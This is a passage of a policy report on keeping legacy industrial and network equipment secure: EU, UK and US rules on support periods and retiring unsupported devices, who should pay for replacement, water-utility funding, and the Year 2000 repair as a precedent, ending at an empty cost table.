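The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) entered into force on 10 December 2024 and covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. From 11 December 2027, when its main duties begin to apply, makers will have to design products to meet security requirements, such as protection against unauthorised access, and deal with flaws throughout a "support period".

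The maker sets a product's support period under the European Union's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* (2024). The period must reflect how long users can reasonably expect to use the product and last at least five years, unless the product will be in use for less. Patches are normally free. The maker must tell buyers the month and year when support will end, and keep each patch available for at least ten years after releasing it.

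The European Commission's original 2022 proposal required support for the product's expected lifetime or five years, whichever was shorter. Legislators made five years the minimum instead of the maximum, which matters a great deal for industrial equipment. If a plant installs a controller in January 2028 and runs it until 2043, five years of support would leave it without patches for its last ten years, while ten years of support would shorten that gap to five.

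The act doesn't specify a support period for controllers, though its introductory recitals state that industrial control systems often stay in use for much longer than five years. A maker must record its reasons for the period it chose, and national authorities can check them. If support periods for a type of product prove too short, the Commission can set a longer minimum. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

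Longer support does not fix the security flaws in a shared protocol. The recitals accept that some products have to follow widely used standards with outdated security, if the maker justifies this in its risk assessment. A controller sold in 2028 might therefore still accept basic Modbus. Plants that must connect new equipment to old need this exception, but it could also keep the old protocol in use for another generation of controllers.

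### What the act does for products already sold

The European Union's *Article 69 Transitional provisions* (2024) exempts products that reached the market before 11 December 2027 from the act's main duties, unless someone substantially modifies them on or after that date. The act will therefore not lead to new patches for the water utility's controller.

Old designs are not exempt, however, because EU product law applies to each unit according to when it reached the market. A maker still selling a 2015 model in 2028 has to bring the new units up to standard. The US rules for medical devices in section 524B are weaker here because they let makers keep selling a model that regulators cleared earlier. The EU act does exempt spare parts that replace identical components and follow the same specifications. Since October 2025, Siemens has offered its S7-300 family only as spare parts or through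 repair, so plants could presumably keep fitting replacement modules into the 2030s.

One duty does cover products sold years ago. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Makers must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to limit the danger.

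If attackers began using a hidden flaw in the 2011 controller, its maker would have to warn the utility but would not have to write a patch. The warning could still help, because the utility could disconnect the controller that day. But the duty to warn begins only when the maker has reliable evidence of an attack, so a researcher finding the flaw with AI would not trigger it. The maker may also be unable to reach an owner who bought the controller through a contractor 15 years ago.

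### What NIS2 asks of operators

The EU's NIS2 directive puts duties on organisations that run essential services. It covers 18 sectors, including health, energy and transport, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026). It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations, so a village waterworks with a dozen staff would usually fall outside it.

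Operators must take measures that are "appropriate and proportionate" to their risks, considering the state of the art and the cost. These include controlling access, tracking equipment, handling flaws and checking suppliers. Senior managers must approve the measures, and countries must make it possible to hold those managers liable for failures. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

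NIS2 sets no age limit and does not ban unsupported equipment. The utility would have to list its controller, work out what an intruder could do with it and protect it accordingly, probably by putting it behind a firewall. It could then keep the controller until 2035 if the protection remained adequate. A regulator that considered the protection inadequate could give binding instructions with a deadline, which might in practice force the utility to replace the controller. Unlike a support duty, this approach works for Modbus, because an operator can protect a controller that nobody can patch.

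The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 17 October 2024, and many are late. The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law* reports that on 8 July 2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's top court and asked for daily penalties. The Dutch Senate had approved the Dutch law the day before, to take effect on 15 August, according to Passwork's *NIS2 compliance latest news* (2026). Spain expected to finish in late 2026, while France and Ireland had announced no firm dates. Austria's law was due to take effect on 1 October, according to Fieldfisher's *NIS2 across the EU*.

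NIS2 is a directive, so it places duties on governments and cannot by itself be enforced against a private company. Two identical controllers, one in Germany and one in Ireland, can therefore be under different rules. Passwork, which sells password management software, tells companies that NIS2 binds them even where no national law exists, which is generally wrong.

Skadden's *European Commission Announces Potential NIS2 Cybersecurity Reform With Implementation Well Underway* (2026) says the Commission proposed amendments to the NIS2 directive on 20 January 2026, and mentions possible duties to report ransomware. Countries still writing their first NIS2 law may soon have to revise it.

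### The UK's unfinished bill

The UK has had a risk duty since 2018, when it adopted the EU directive that preceded NIS2. The resulting regulations cover operators of essential services, including companies that supply drinking water to at least 200,000 people. UK regulators assess operators using a framework that allows temporary protections for unsupported systems while the operator moves to supported ones. A large English water company could therefore keep the 2011 controller for now, but its regulator might ask to see a plan for replacing it.

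The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend these rules to data centres and larger managed service providers, which run other organisations' computer systems (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2025). Regulators could also designate critical suppliers. This could matter for old equipment, since several victims of the July 2026 attacks on US water systems had similar network setups from outside suppliers. A regulator can warn one contractor much more easily than it can find all of that contractor's customers.

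Regulated organisations would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours and give fuller details within 72. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), this would apply even if the incident had not yet disrupted a service. A water company that found an intruder exploring its controllers could no longer withhold a report on the grounds that its pumps were still running.

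The bill was not yet law at the start of December 2026. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December. Even after the bill passes, much of it will depend on further regulations, and ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) expects it to have little practical effect until around 2028. In October the government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. That amendment also depends on later regulations.

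A Lords committee said in November that the bill would provide "useful baseline requirements" but that "its scope is limited" (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The bill excludes most of the public sector. The committee wanted ministers to widen its scope and give regulators enough staff and money to enforce the rules. For old equipment, the staff and money may matter more, because a regulator needs engineers to judge whether a firewall adequately protects a controller.

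The bill does not create a duty to provide support. Since April 2024, a separate UK law has required makers of consumer devices to publish how long they will supply security updates. But they can choose the period, and the law does not cover industrial controllers.

### The US deadline for unsupported network equipment

On 5 February 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which orders federal civilian agencies to remove edge devices that their makers no longer support. Edge devices sit at the boundary of a network, where outsiders can reach them, and include routers, firewalls and the gateways that staff use to connect from home. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (CISA, FBI and NCSC, 2026) defines a device as unsupported when its maker has stopped checking it for defects and supplying patches. Hackers working for foreign governments use unsupported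 devices to get into newer systems behind them.

White House policy had already directed agencies to phase out unsupported systems. CISA's directive, BOD 26-02, added dates. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate* and GuidePoint Security's *What is CISA BOD 26-02?* describe them.

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Update unsupported software where a supported version exists, unless the update would harm a critical function |
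| May 2026 | Report which devices they have from CISA's list of unsupported models |
| February 2027 | Remove the listed devices whose support has ended, and make an inventory of all edge devices that are unsupported or will be within a year |
| August 2027 | Remove the remaining unsupported edge devices |
| February 2028 | Have a lasting process for finding devices and removing them before support ends |

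The 2011 controller would be exempt even if a federal agency owned it, because the directive excludes operational technology, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. GuidePoint, which sells security services, lists industrial controllers as edge devices, but it appears to be using a broader definition than the directive's. If the National Park Service used the controller to pump water at a campsite, it could keep the controller but would have to replace the unsupported router beside it. CISA's directives do not bind city utilities, so a city utility would not have to replace either device.

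Replacing the router would still help, because an attacker could no longer use its old flaws to reach the controller, and the new router could limit who connects. But CISA chose equipment that is heavily attacked and fairly simple to replace. Controllers are harder to replace, so the directive's success would not show that a deadline could work for them.

CISA had already ordered a faster removal in September 2025, during a hacking campaign against Cisco firewalls. It told agencies to look for signs of intrusion and disconnect models that had reached the end of support. The 2026 directive makes removal routine, so agencies don't have to wait for an attack.

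Neither CISA nor the agencies appear to have published figures on compliance, and the first general removal deadline is still two months away. A related audit gives some reason to doubt that agencies will comply. The White House budget office told agencies to complete inventories of their connected devices, including operational technology, by September 2024. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that 15 of the 22 agencies it reviewed had established an inventory. Eleven were keeping theirs up to date, ten had recorded all the required details, and only seven had done all three. Agencies cited technical problems, a lack of resources and competing priorities.

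CISA ordered different inventories from these, and routers may be easier to count than ceiling sensors. But an agency cannot remove a device it doesn't know it has, so some of the oldest equipment could still be running after the August 2027 deadline.

CISA has been more flexible about patching. In June 2026 it issued another directive that ranks security updates by risk, citing AI's effect on the number of flaws and the speed of attacks, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA releases binding operational directive on prioritizing security updates based on risk*. Agencies can leave some less urgent flaws until the next system upgrade. This makes sense for supported products, but unsupported routers won't get any more patches.

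### Cost and the loss of working equipment

Opponents of support duties point to the cost for manufacturers, which have to keep engineers, old tools and test equipment for products they no longer sell. In 2022 the Commission estimated that complying with its proposed act would cost about €29 billion, while fewer security incidents would save businesses €180 billion to €290 billion a year. The savings are much less certain than the costs because they depend on how many attacks the rules prevent. The stronger argument for a support duty is that one patch can serve every owner, as with hospital scanners.

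Requirements to retire equipment put the immediate cost on its owners. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects federal agencies to need to spend heavily over two years, and some to replace entire systems. Agencies will discard routers that still work, and every replacement carries some risk of an outage. Replacement is easier to justify for a router exposed to the internet than for a controller on a private network. Exempting operational technology therefore avoids the most disruptive replacements, but it leaves the equipment that stays in service longest without a retirement deadline.

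Tying a retirement date to the maker's support also lets the maker force customers to buy again by ending support early. Competition limits this because customers can switch brands, but a plant built around one company's controllers cannot switch easily. A minimum support period would reduce the problem, which is a good reason to adopt one before extending forced retirement to industrial equipment. CISA's directive is not accompanied by such a minimum.

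EU countries have some freedom to add their own retirement rules. They generally cannot add security requirements for selling products that the Cyber Resilience Act covers. But they can restrict the purchase or use of products for specific purposes such as national security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate, according to Clifford Chance's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2024).

### Makers that withdraw

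A maker may also decide that an old product isn't worth updating. Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU in 2024 because of new cybersecurity rules for cars, though it went on selling the car elsewhere. Controller makers could do the same before December 2027. If buyers have other options, the loss of an insecure model is what the law intended. But a plant that needs a compatible part may stock up on old units before the deadline, and the act imposes no duty to support units that reach the market before then.

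The spare-parts exemption should prevent some of these shortages. If a maker is about to close and can no longer meet its duties, the act also requires it to warn the authorities and its users, but it doesn't make anyone else take over the patches. The recitals suggest that makers consider releasing their source code when support ends, which could let another company continue the work, but this is voluntary. Owners who want more certainty could negotiate access to the code before they buy.

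### Compliance on paper

Risk duties are the easiest to satisfy with documents. A utility can conclude in its risk assessment every year that its firewall is adequate and never check whether a contractor has plugged in a modem. Flack (2026), in *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze*, describes the overlapping UK and EU rules that heads of security now have to manage. A small team may spend time on reports that it could have spent searching its sites.

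A fixed date is easier to check, because an inspector can see whether the router is still there. Ofcom made a similar argument when it banned the leasing of global titles instead of policing how careful each lessor had been. But a fixed date works only for equipment that owners can realistically replace in time. For the 2011 controller, a regulator could instead ask for things an inspector can test, such as an outside scan for open connections, a drill in manual operation and a replacement date signed by the utility's managers.

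## Who pays for replacement

The owner usually pays for new equipment, although much of the benefit goes to patients, water customers or people on other telephone networks. Owners therefore tend to replace less than would be best for everyone affected. Governments can shift the cost to customers, taxpayers or manufacturers, but this also changes who has a reason to act.

### Why owners spend too little

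Suppose a town's water utility could replace its old pump controllers for $100,000. If it keeps them, attacks will cost the utility $40,000 on average, mostly in repairs and overtime, and will cost its customers $110,000 in illness, closed businesses and bottled water. Replacement would prevent $150,000 in losses, but only $40,000 of that would be the utility's. A manager who looks only at the utility's accounts will keep the old controllers.

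Economists call the customers' $110,000 an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one making the decision. *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, compares insecure computers to air pollution because the people who connect them to the internet don't bear the full consequences.

Ross Anderson made the basic argument in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He argued that trouble is likely whenever the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails, and used bank fraud as his example. When an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much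 less fraud even though they spent less on security.

A related problem is split incentives, where one party chooses the equipment and another lives with the result. For example, a scanner's maker picks the operating system, and the hospital is left with it when support ends. A plant comparing two controllers can see their price and speed more easily than the quality of their firmware, so a maker that spends more on security may be unable to charge for it. Anderson and Moore compare this to a used-car market in which buyers cannot recognise the good cars and so won't pay what they are worth.

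The size of the externality depends on how systems are connected. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) points out that water systems are generally separate, so an attack on one usually affects only its own community. New controllers would therefore mostly benefit the utility's own customers, who could pay for them through their bills. When an operator leases out global titles, the harm usually falls on other operators' customers, who have no vote or contract that could influence the lessor, so the case for outside intervention is stronger.

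A security upgrade to a shared protocol, such as Diameter, may bring little benefit until many others have adopted it. Anderson and Moore note that two secure internet protocols, SSH and IPsec, spread because a company could benefit from using them internally before anyone else did. A plant that adopts secure Modbus gets a similar immediate benefit. A railroad whose locomotives work with other companies' trains benefits less at first, so subsidizing the first adopters would probably do more good for railroads.

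### The least-cost avoider

Legal scholars have proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on the least-cost avoider, which *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) defines as the party who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. If that party has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to prevent it, and nobody wastes money on a more expensive precaution. The idea comes largely from the American scholar and judge Guido Calabresi.

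Suppose a maker could patch a scanner for $500,000, while each of the 400 hospitals that own one would have to spend $20,000 to isolate it. The hospitals would spend $8 million in total, so the maker is the least-cost avoider. If a utility's controller has no password, the utility is the least-cost avoider because it can set one in minutes. If the maker has closed or the hardware cannot take a patch, the owner may be the only party left able to act. Who should pay therefore depends on what stands in the way of repair, and a law that always charged the same party would often charge the wrong one.

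Liability can also fail when neither party knows what prevention would cost the other. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that each may then hold back, hoping the other will act, because one party's precautions reduce the other's risk of having to pay. They find that fines work better because a regulator can fine a party for breaking a safety rule even if no accident has happened. Their argument fits strangers who cannot talk to each other, such as two drivers about to collide, but a hospital and a scanner maker can settle responsibilities in a contract. The theory also assumes that only one party needs to take precautions, whereas security agencies want both patches and firewalls.

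A small town may be the least-cost avoider, able to replace its own controllers for less than anyone else could, and still not have the money. In that case, a government can leave the work to the town and raise the money from a wider group.

### Customers, through their bills

A utility normally recovers its costs from customers. This is fair in that the people who use the water pay to protect it, but water is already expensive to provide. The American Water Works Association (AWWA), the largest group representing US water utilities, estimates that drinking water systems need $2.1 trillion to $2.4 trillion over the next 25 years, and calls cybersecurity a growing part of the cost (AWWA, August 2026). Divided among the 324 million people whom community water systems serve, that is about $260 to $300 per person each year, mostly for things other than security.

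Local politics often keeps water bills down. Voters notice a higher bill immediately but may never learn of an attack that the money prevented. Aspen Institute's *Cybersecurity on Tap* blames the water sector's weakness partly on its dependence on "local political will to raise rates". Local governments or special districts own most utilities, so a new controller may also have to compete for funding with schools, roads and police, according to Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026).

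Private water companies usually have to justify their prices to a state commission, which generally lets them recover reasonable spending and earn a return on investment. Their trade group, the National Association of Water Companies, said on 5 August that more than 90% of its members had comprehensive cybersecurity plans, while many utilities lacked even basic protections (NAWC, 2026). Regulated prices may help explain the difference, but so may the companies' size. The figure is also the association's own, and a company can have a plan without having protected its plants.

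Price regulation can encourage a company to replace equipment even where monitoring it would be cheaper, if the company earns a return on a new controller but only recovers the cost of an employee who monitors the old one. In 2023 the US energy regulator FERC partly addressed this by letting electricity companies treat some voluntary cybersecurity expenses as investments, spread them over up to five years and earn a return on the part not yet recovered from customers. It dropped a proposal to add two percentage points to the return, which would have charged customers more for the same protection.

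Paying for replacement through customers' bills works worst for small utilities. The Congressional Research Service reports that 81% of community water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and that together they supply only 7% of the people served by community systems. On average, each of these small systems serves fewer than 600 people. A $50,000 controller upgrade would cost more than $80 per resident in a town that size, but 50 cents per resident in a city of 100,000.

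### Taxpayers, and the removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment

The United States has tested taxpayer funding on a large scale by paying telephone and internet companies to remove equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The government considered the equipment a national security risk because it distrusted the manufacturers. A patch from them could not have resolved that concern, so the companies had to replace working equipment, as they would if it had an unpatchable flaw.

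Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020, before the companies had submitted their costs. The FCC later approved estimates totalling $4.98 billion, leaving a shortfall of $3.08 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The FCC could at first cover about 39.5% of approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). Companies repeatedly told the FCC that the shortfall was delaying their work.

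Four years after the first appropriation, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. Most companies with two million or fewer customers then received enough to cover all their approved costs, and had until 8 May 2026 to finish. By 15 June they had completed 53 of 126 projects (42%), up from 13 the previous December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Companies seem to have completed much more work with full funding and an approaching deadline than they had with partial funding.

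Funding removed only some of the delays. In the latest progress updates, about 35% of companies reported trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% a shortage of workers, 15% bad weather and 11% problems with permits or access to sites. These figures may overstate the obstacles, because a company could get an extension only by showing that it was not at fault for the delay. The FCC granted extensions to most companies that had not finished, although it had rejected two requests in March for lack of evidence.

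By late May the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 30% of the estimated total. It pays for specific, documented expenses and has judged less than 0.1% of payments improper. It also proposed a $14,000 penalty for a company that refused to let inspectors in. This suggests a government can fund thousands of equipment purchases without losing much to waste if it checks invoices and visits sites.

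In September 2026 the FCC repaid the loan from an auction of radio frequencies that had raised $3.57 billion in winning bids. The programme therefore didn't need a new tax, but it used public money that the government could have spent on something else. Water utilities have no comparable asset to auction.

A similar programme for old controllers would be harder to define. The FCC could work from a list of banned suppliers, but a water programme would have to decide which controllers were dangerous enough to replace and which needed only a firewall. The programme should at least collect cost estimates before Congress sets the budget. Otherwise the funding may again cover only a fraction of the cost, and utilities would gain little from a half-finished replacement.

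### Manufacturers, through liability or longer support

Makers sometimes replace a dangerous product, as Medtronic did with its insulin pumps, but owners usually pay for replacements. Anderson and Moore wrote in 2006 that software vendors had "succeeded in dumping most software risks" on others. A duty to support products, like the EU's, makes the maker pay for patches. Liability would also make the maker pay for harm, which could give it a reason to offer replacements where a patch is impossible.

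The effect depends on the rule. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explain that a party with no liability will spend as little as possible on prevention. Under strict liability it pays for the harm however careful it was. Under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which an American judge, Learned Hand, expressed as a formula. A party is negligent if

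*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss.

Suppose a patch would cost a maker $200,000 and an attack would cause $20 million of harm. If the chance of an attack is 0.5%, the expected loss is $100,000, and leaving the flaw alone is not negligent. If AI makes the attack easier and the chance rises to 2%, the expected loss becomes $400,000, and the maker should write the patch. AI can therefore make it negligent to leave a flaw unpatched, even though the product hasn't changed. In practice, a court would struggle to estimate either probability.

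Negligence law also does little to get old equipment out of service. In Schäfer and Schönenberger's example, an activity is worth 100 to the person doing it, reasonable precautions cost 80 and the remaining harm to others is 30. A person who takes the precautions is not liable for the remaining harm, so they gain 20 and continue, although society loses 10. An owner who keeps an old controller behind a good firewall may be in the same position if a court considers the firewall reasonable.

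The EU has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. Products sold before then remain under the previous rules. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, and a maker can be liable for failing to supply a security update that was within its control. But the directive compensates individuals for harm such as injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data, so a water company could not use it to recover the cost of a new controller.

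Liability is also difficult to insure, because one software flaw can affect all of a maker's customers on the same day, whereas a fire usually damages one building. Anderson and Moore doubted that even Microsoft could buy insurance if it were liable for the harm caused by flaws in its software. A smaller controller maker might leave the market or go bankrupt, and its customers would then lose their source of patches. New liability would also be hard to justify for equipment sold in 1998, since the maker could not have included the cost in the price. Liability therefore suits future products better than controllers already in service.

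### Victims and AI developers

If nobody pays for replacement, the people harmed by attacks bear the losses. Residents had to boil water after some of the July 2026 attacks, and patients lost appointments after WannaCry. Victims like these have little chance to protect themselves beforehand. A water customer cannot choose another supplier's pipes, and a phone user cannot tell which foreign operators have leased out access to their networks. Leaving the losses with victims avoids a tax or a higher bill, but it also lets an owner who doesn't bear the full loss decide whether to replace the system.

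AI developers could also contribute, on the grounds that their products make attacks cheaper. Anderson describes a similar proposal by the economist Hal Varian for attacks that flood a website with traffic from many hijacked computers. Varian wanted the operators of the networks that the traffic came from to pay, because they could press customers to secure their machines. An AI developer can likewise watch for misuse and block the customers responsible.

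In 2024, California's legislature passed a form of this liability in SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. If a developer of one of the largest models had broken the bill's safety duties, the state could have sued it over certain disasters, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would not have created a fund for replacing old equipment, and a flooded pumping station would have fallen far below its threshold.

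So far AI developers have mainly offered services, such as OpenAI's $1 billion programme of subsidised access and support. A compulsory levy could raise money for new controllers, but the July attacks are a weak justification for one because there is no public evidence that the attackers used AI. A levy would also leave much of the problem unaddressed if attackers used downloadable models, whose use developers cannot supervise. Unless companies with better safeguards paid less, the levy would give developers little reason to prevent misuse.

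### What water utilities asked for and received

On 5 August 2026 AWWA wrote to the leaders of Congress, asking for federal money, training and better information sharing (AWWA, 2026). It also asked for regulation, although it had helped to defeat the EPA's inspections three years earlier. Kevin Morley, its federal relations manager, said, "We need minimum requirements" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). AWWA wanted water professionals to help write the rules and opposed a single standard for systems of every size.

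The table shows where its main requests stood in August and early September. Most of the information comes from the Congressional Research Service and *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026) by FDD, a Washington research institute.

| Request | What it would do | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed grants for midsize and large systems | Pay for protection against cyberattacks and natural hazards | Part of a Senate water bill |
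| Support for joining WaterISAC | Help with fees for a warning service that only 1% of community systems belong to | In the Senate bill, while a separate bill was stuck in a subcommittee |
| Cybersecurity "circuit riders" | Send advisers to rural utilities | In the House and Senate versions of the farm bill |
| Renewed state and local cybersecurity grants | Help states and towns pay for security | The administration had not sought new funding |
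| A Water Risk and Resilience Organization | Write minimum requirements under EPA oversight | No hearing by late August |

AWWA's published list did not put a price on these requests or include a dedicated fund for replacing old controllers. ASIS International reports that Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, called for at least $3 billion over several years for the state and local grants, with some reserved for replacing ageing water controls.

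The Water Cyber Shield Act would authorise $300 million a year for security through the state revolving funds and give small systems priority, according to Route Fifty's *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks* (2026). Split equally among the country's roughly 150,000 drinking water and wastewater systems, that is $2,000 a year each, which might buy a firewall but seldom a new control system. The revolving funds also give much of their help as low-interest loans, so customers would still repay part of the money through their bills.

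Even if a bill passes, Congress has to provide the money separately. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress had never specified funding for two programmes it had already authorised, one to support security projects at small systems and the other to help utilities adopt advanced technology. Congress has funded another grant programme since 2023, but only systems serving at least 10,000 people can apply. The EPA has announced $11.75 million from that programme for ten projects.

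Small utilities first received free advice. The Water Watch Center, which the National Rural Water Association and a University of Chicago project launched on 7 August, offers them help from private security companies. More than 100 systems had contacted it by late November (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). That is a quick start, but more than 44,000 community systems are small enough to qualify. The White House's pilot in Texas began on 31 August and will last six months. FDD reports that rural utilities in an earlier US Department of Agriculture pilot were most willing to take part when somebody visited them and spoke plainly. The pilot completed 24 full assessments in a year, so personal help may be hard to provide quickly across the country.

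Meanwhile, a much larger source of federal money, a $43 billion increase in water funding, had ended by November (Mihaly, 2026, *The $43 Billion Water Boost Is Over. Now What?*). That money was mainly for ordinary infrastructure, but without it towns will find it harder to fund new controllers as well as new pipes.

### Grants that reward delay and mandates without money

Grants can discourage owners from acting early. If a town thinks there is an even chance that Congress will pay for a $100,000 upgrade next year, waiting saves it $50,000 on average. It will wait unless it expects a year's delay to cost more than that. A neighbouring town that has already raised its rates and replaced its controllers gets nothing, and its residents may help pay for the other town's upgrade through their federal taxes.

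The Huawei and ZTE programme limited this problem by covering only equipment that companies had obtained by 30 June 2020, so nobody could buy more in the hope of a refund. A water programme could use a similar cut-off and repay part of what early movers had spent. It could also refuse to replace a controller until the utility had taken it off the internet and set a password, since both steps are cheap. These conditions matter most for utilities that could pay but prefer to wait. A town with no money can't pay for replacement, and a loan or a half-price grant may not change that.

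Mandates without funding give every owner a reason to act, but a small utility has fewer customers to share the cost and may have no one who can do the work. Exempting small systems, as the law on risk assessments does, spares them the burden but leaves most systems with no federal duty to examine their own weaknesses.

New York has combined the two approaches. It announced cybersecurity standards for drinking water and wastewater systems in March 2026, and in August awarded more than $9 million to 153 local projects, or about $59,000 per project, according to Heyward (2026), in *New York awards $9M to protect water systems after cyberattacks*. Fisher and Needelman (2026), in *State to grant $5.4 M to 150 NY municipalities*, report a lower total, which averages $36,000 per municipality. Either average could pay for useful protections or a small upgrade, but probably not for replacing a whole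 plant's controls.

Rural hospitals face larger bills. A single scanner can cost millions of dollars, and a hospital cannot freely raise its prices to pay for one, because public insurance programmes set much of what it receives. The South Carolina pilot has no published budget for new equipment. In 2025 Congress created a $50 billion rural health fund, spread over five years. States may spend it on cybersecurity equipment, but staffing and medical care draw on the same money. If a regulator ordered a hospital to retire its only CT scanner without helping to pay for another, patients could lose the service.

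## The Year 2000 repair and other migrations with a deadline

In the late 1990s, companies and governments around the world repaired or replaced old computer systems before a deadline that nobody could postpone. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would misread the year 2000. The United States alone spent about $100 billion on the work, and the date passed without serious disruption. This effort is the closest precedent for replacing legacy infrastructure on a large scale, though people still disagree about how much of the spending was necessary. A migration to encryption that quantum computers cannot break is now under way, also with a deadline, and AI has made it more urgent.

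### The two-digit year and its repairs

Suppose a water company's maintenance program calculates a pump's age by subtracting the installation year from the current year, using only the last two digits of each. For a pump installed in 1985, it gets 99 − 85 = 14 in 1999. In 2000 it gets 00 − 85 = −85, and may then reject the record, print nonsense or stop. Many real faults were similar. The utilities board in Knoxville, Tennessee, printed hundreds of bills due in January 1900 or 2099, and a Japanese university's device for measuring bone density miscalculated patients' ages, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

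Programmers had left out the first two digits of the year to save computer memory, which was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s. The committee's earlier report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, explained that the programmers expected owners to replace the programs before the shortcut caused trouble. Like much legacy equipment, the programs stayed in use longer than their designers had planned.

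The thorough repair was to widen the year field to four digits. An article in The New York Review of Books called this straightforward in concept but "huge and tedious" in practice, because dates could be buried in obscure parts of a program. Programmers also had to convert the stored records and change every other program that read them.

A cheaper repair, called windowing, kept the two digits and added a rule for reading them. With a cut-off of 30, a program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. The old records can stay as they are, but this only postpones the fault, because in 2030 the program will read the new year as 1930. The Senate committee also warned that two systems with different cut-offs could misread each other's dates. If one uses 30 and the other 50, the first reads 40 as 1940 and the second reads it as 2040. Some owners, mostly outside the United States,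 set their computers' clocks back, which kept the machines running with the wrong date.

A related fault will occur in January 2038, when some versions of the Unix operating system, which count time in seconds from the start of 1970, will run out of room in the counter. The committee did not expect widespread problems, partly because people had learned to watch for such dates. But a plant that installs a controller in 2026 and keeps it for 15 years will still be running it in 2038, so buyers should ask now whether a controller has this fault.

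### How governments organised the work

US agencies first had to find out what they owned. In 1997 GAO, Congress's audit agency, published *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, a guide that told them to list their most important systems, plan the conversions and set aside enough resources for testing. In May 1997 the White House budget office reported that about 21% of the most important systems at 24 departments and agencies were ready, and GAO called progress slow. Many agencies and companies found that their equipment records were inaccurate or missing, and some documented their old systems for the first time.

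In February 1998 President Bill Clinton created a council, chaired by John Koskinen, to coordinate the work. It set up more than 20 working groups, each pairing a federal agency with an industry's trade associations. A House subcommittee graded agencies every quarter, and the Senate committee held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters, which helped move responsibility from technical staff to top managers. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) credited much of the government's success to this kind of regular reporting and oversight.

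Companies were less willing to reveal their progress. In early 1999 the Senate committee reported that certain key sectors showed "extreme reluctance" to disclose it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, reminded listed companies that its fraud rules covered what they told investors about their readiness. It also took action against stockbroking firms that failed to report their own readiness.

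Congress passed two laws to reduce the legal risks of cooperation. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 limited the liability of companies that shared information in good faith and eased the fear that sharing it with competitors would break antitrust law. The Y2K Act of July 1999 discouraged frivolous lawsuits and encouraged the parties to fix problems before going to court. Congress also provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds, including $1.1 billion for the Defense Department.

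Some of the information went directly to equipment owners. The FDA, for example, ran a website that listed medical devices and linked to their makers' statements about the date change. A hospital could look up a scanner without writing to the manufacturer.

Britain and Australia ran similar programmes. Action 2000, an agency set up by the British government, received £70 million in 1997 to train small and medium-sized businesses, according to *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005). Australia's federal government spent about A$544 million, nearly all of it on its own systems. Italy did much less. Its official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and it repaired only its critical systems.

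International cooperation also started late. About 120 countries sent delegates to the United Nations' first meeting on the problem in December 1998, and Koskinen thought half of them weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries attended the next meeting six months later, and by then nearly all had begun serious national programmes.

### What it cost

There was no agreed way to count the cost. One common rule of thumb was a dollar to check, repair and test each line of code. The US and worldwide figures below come from the Senate committee's report, and the Australian one from Quiggin.

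| What the estimate covers | Amount | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
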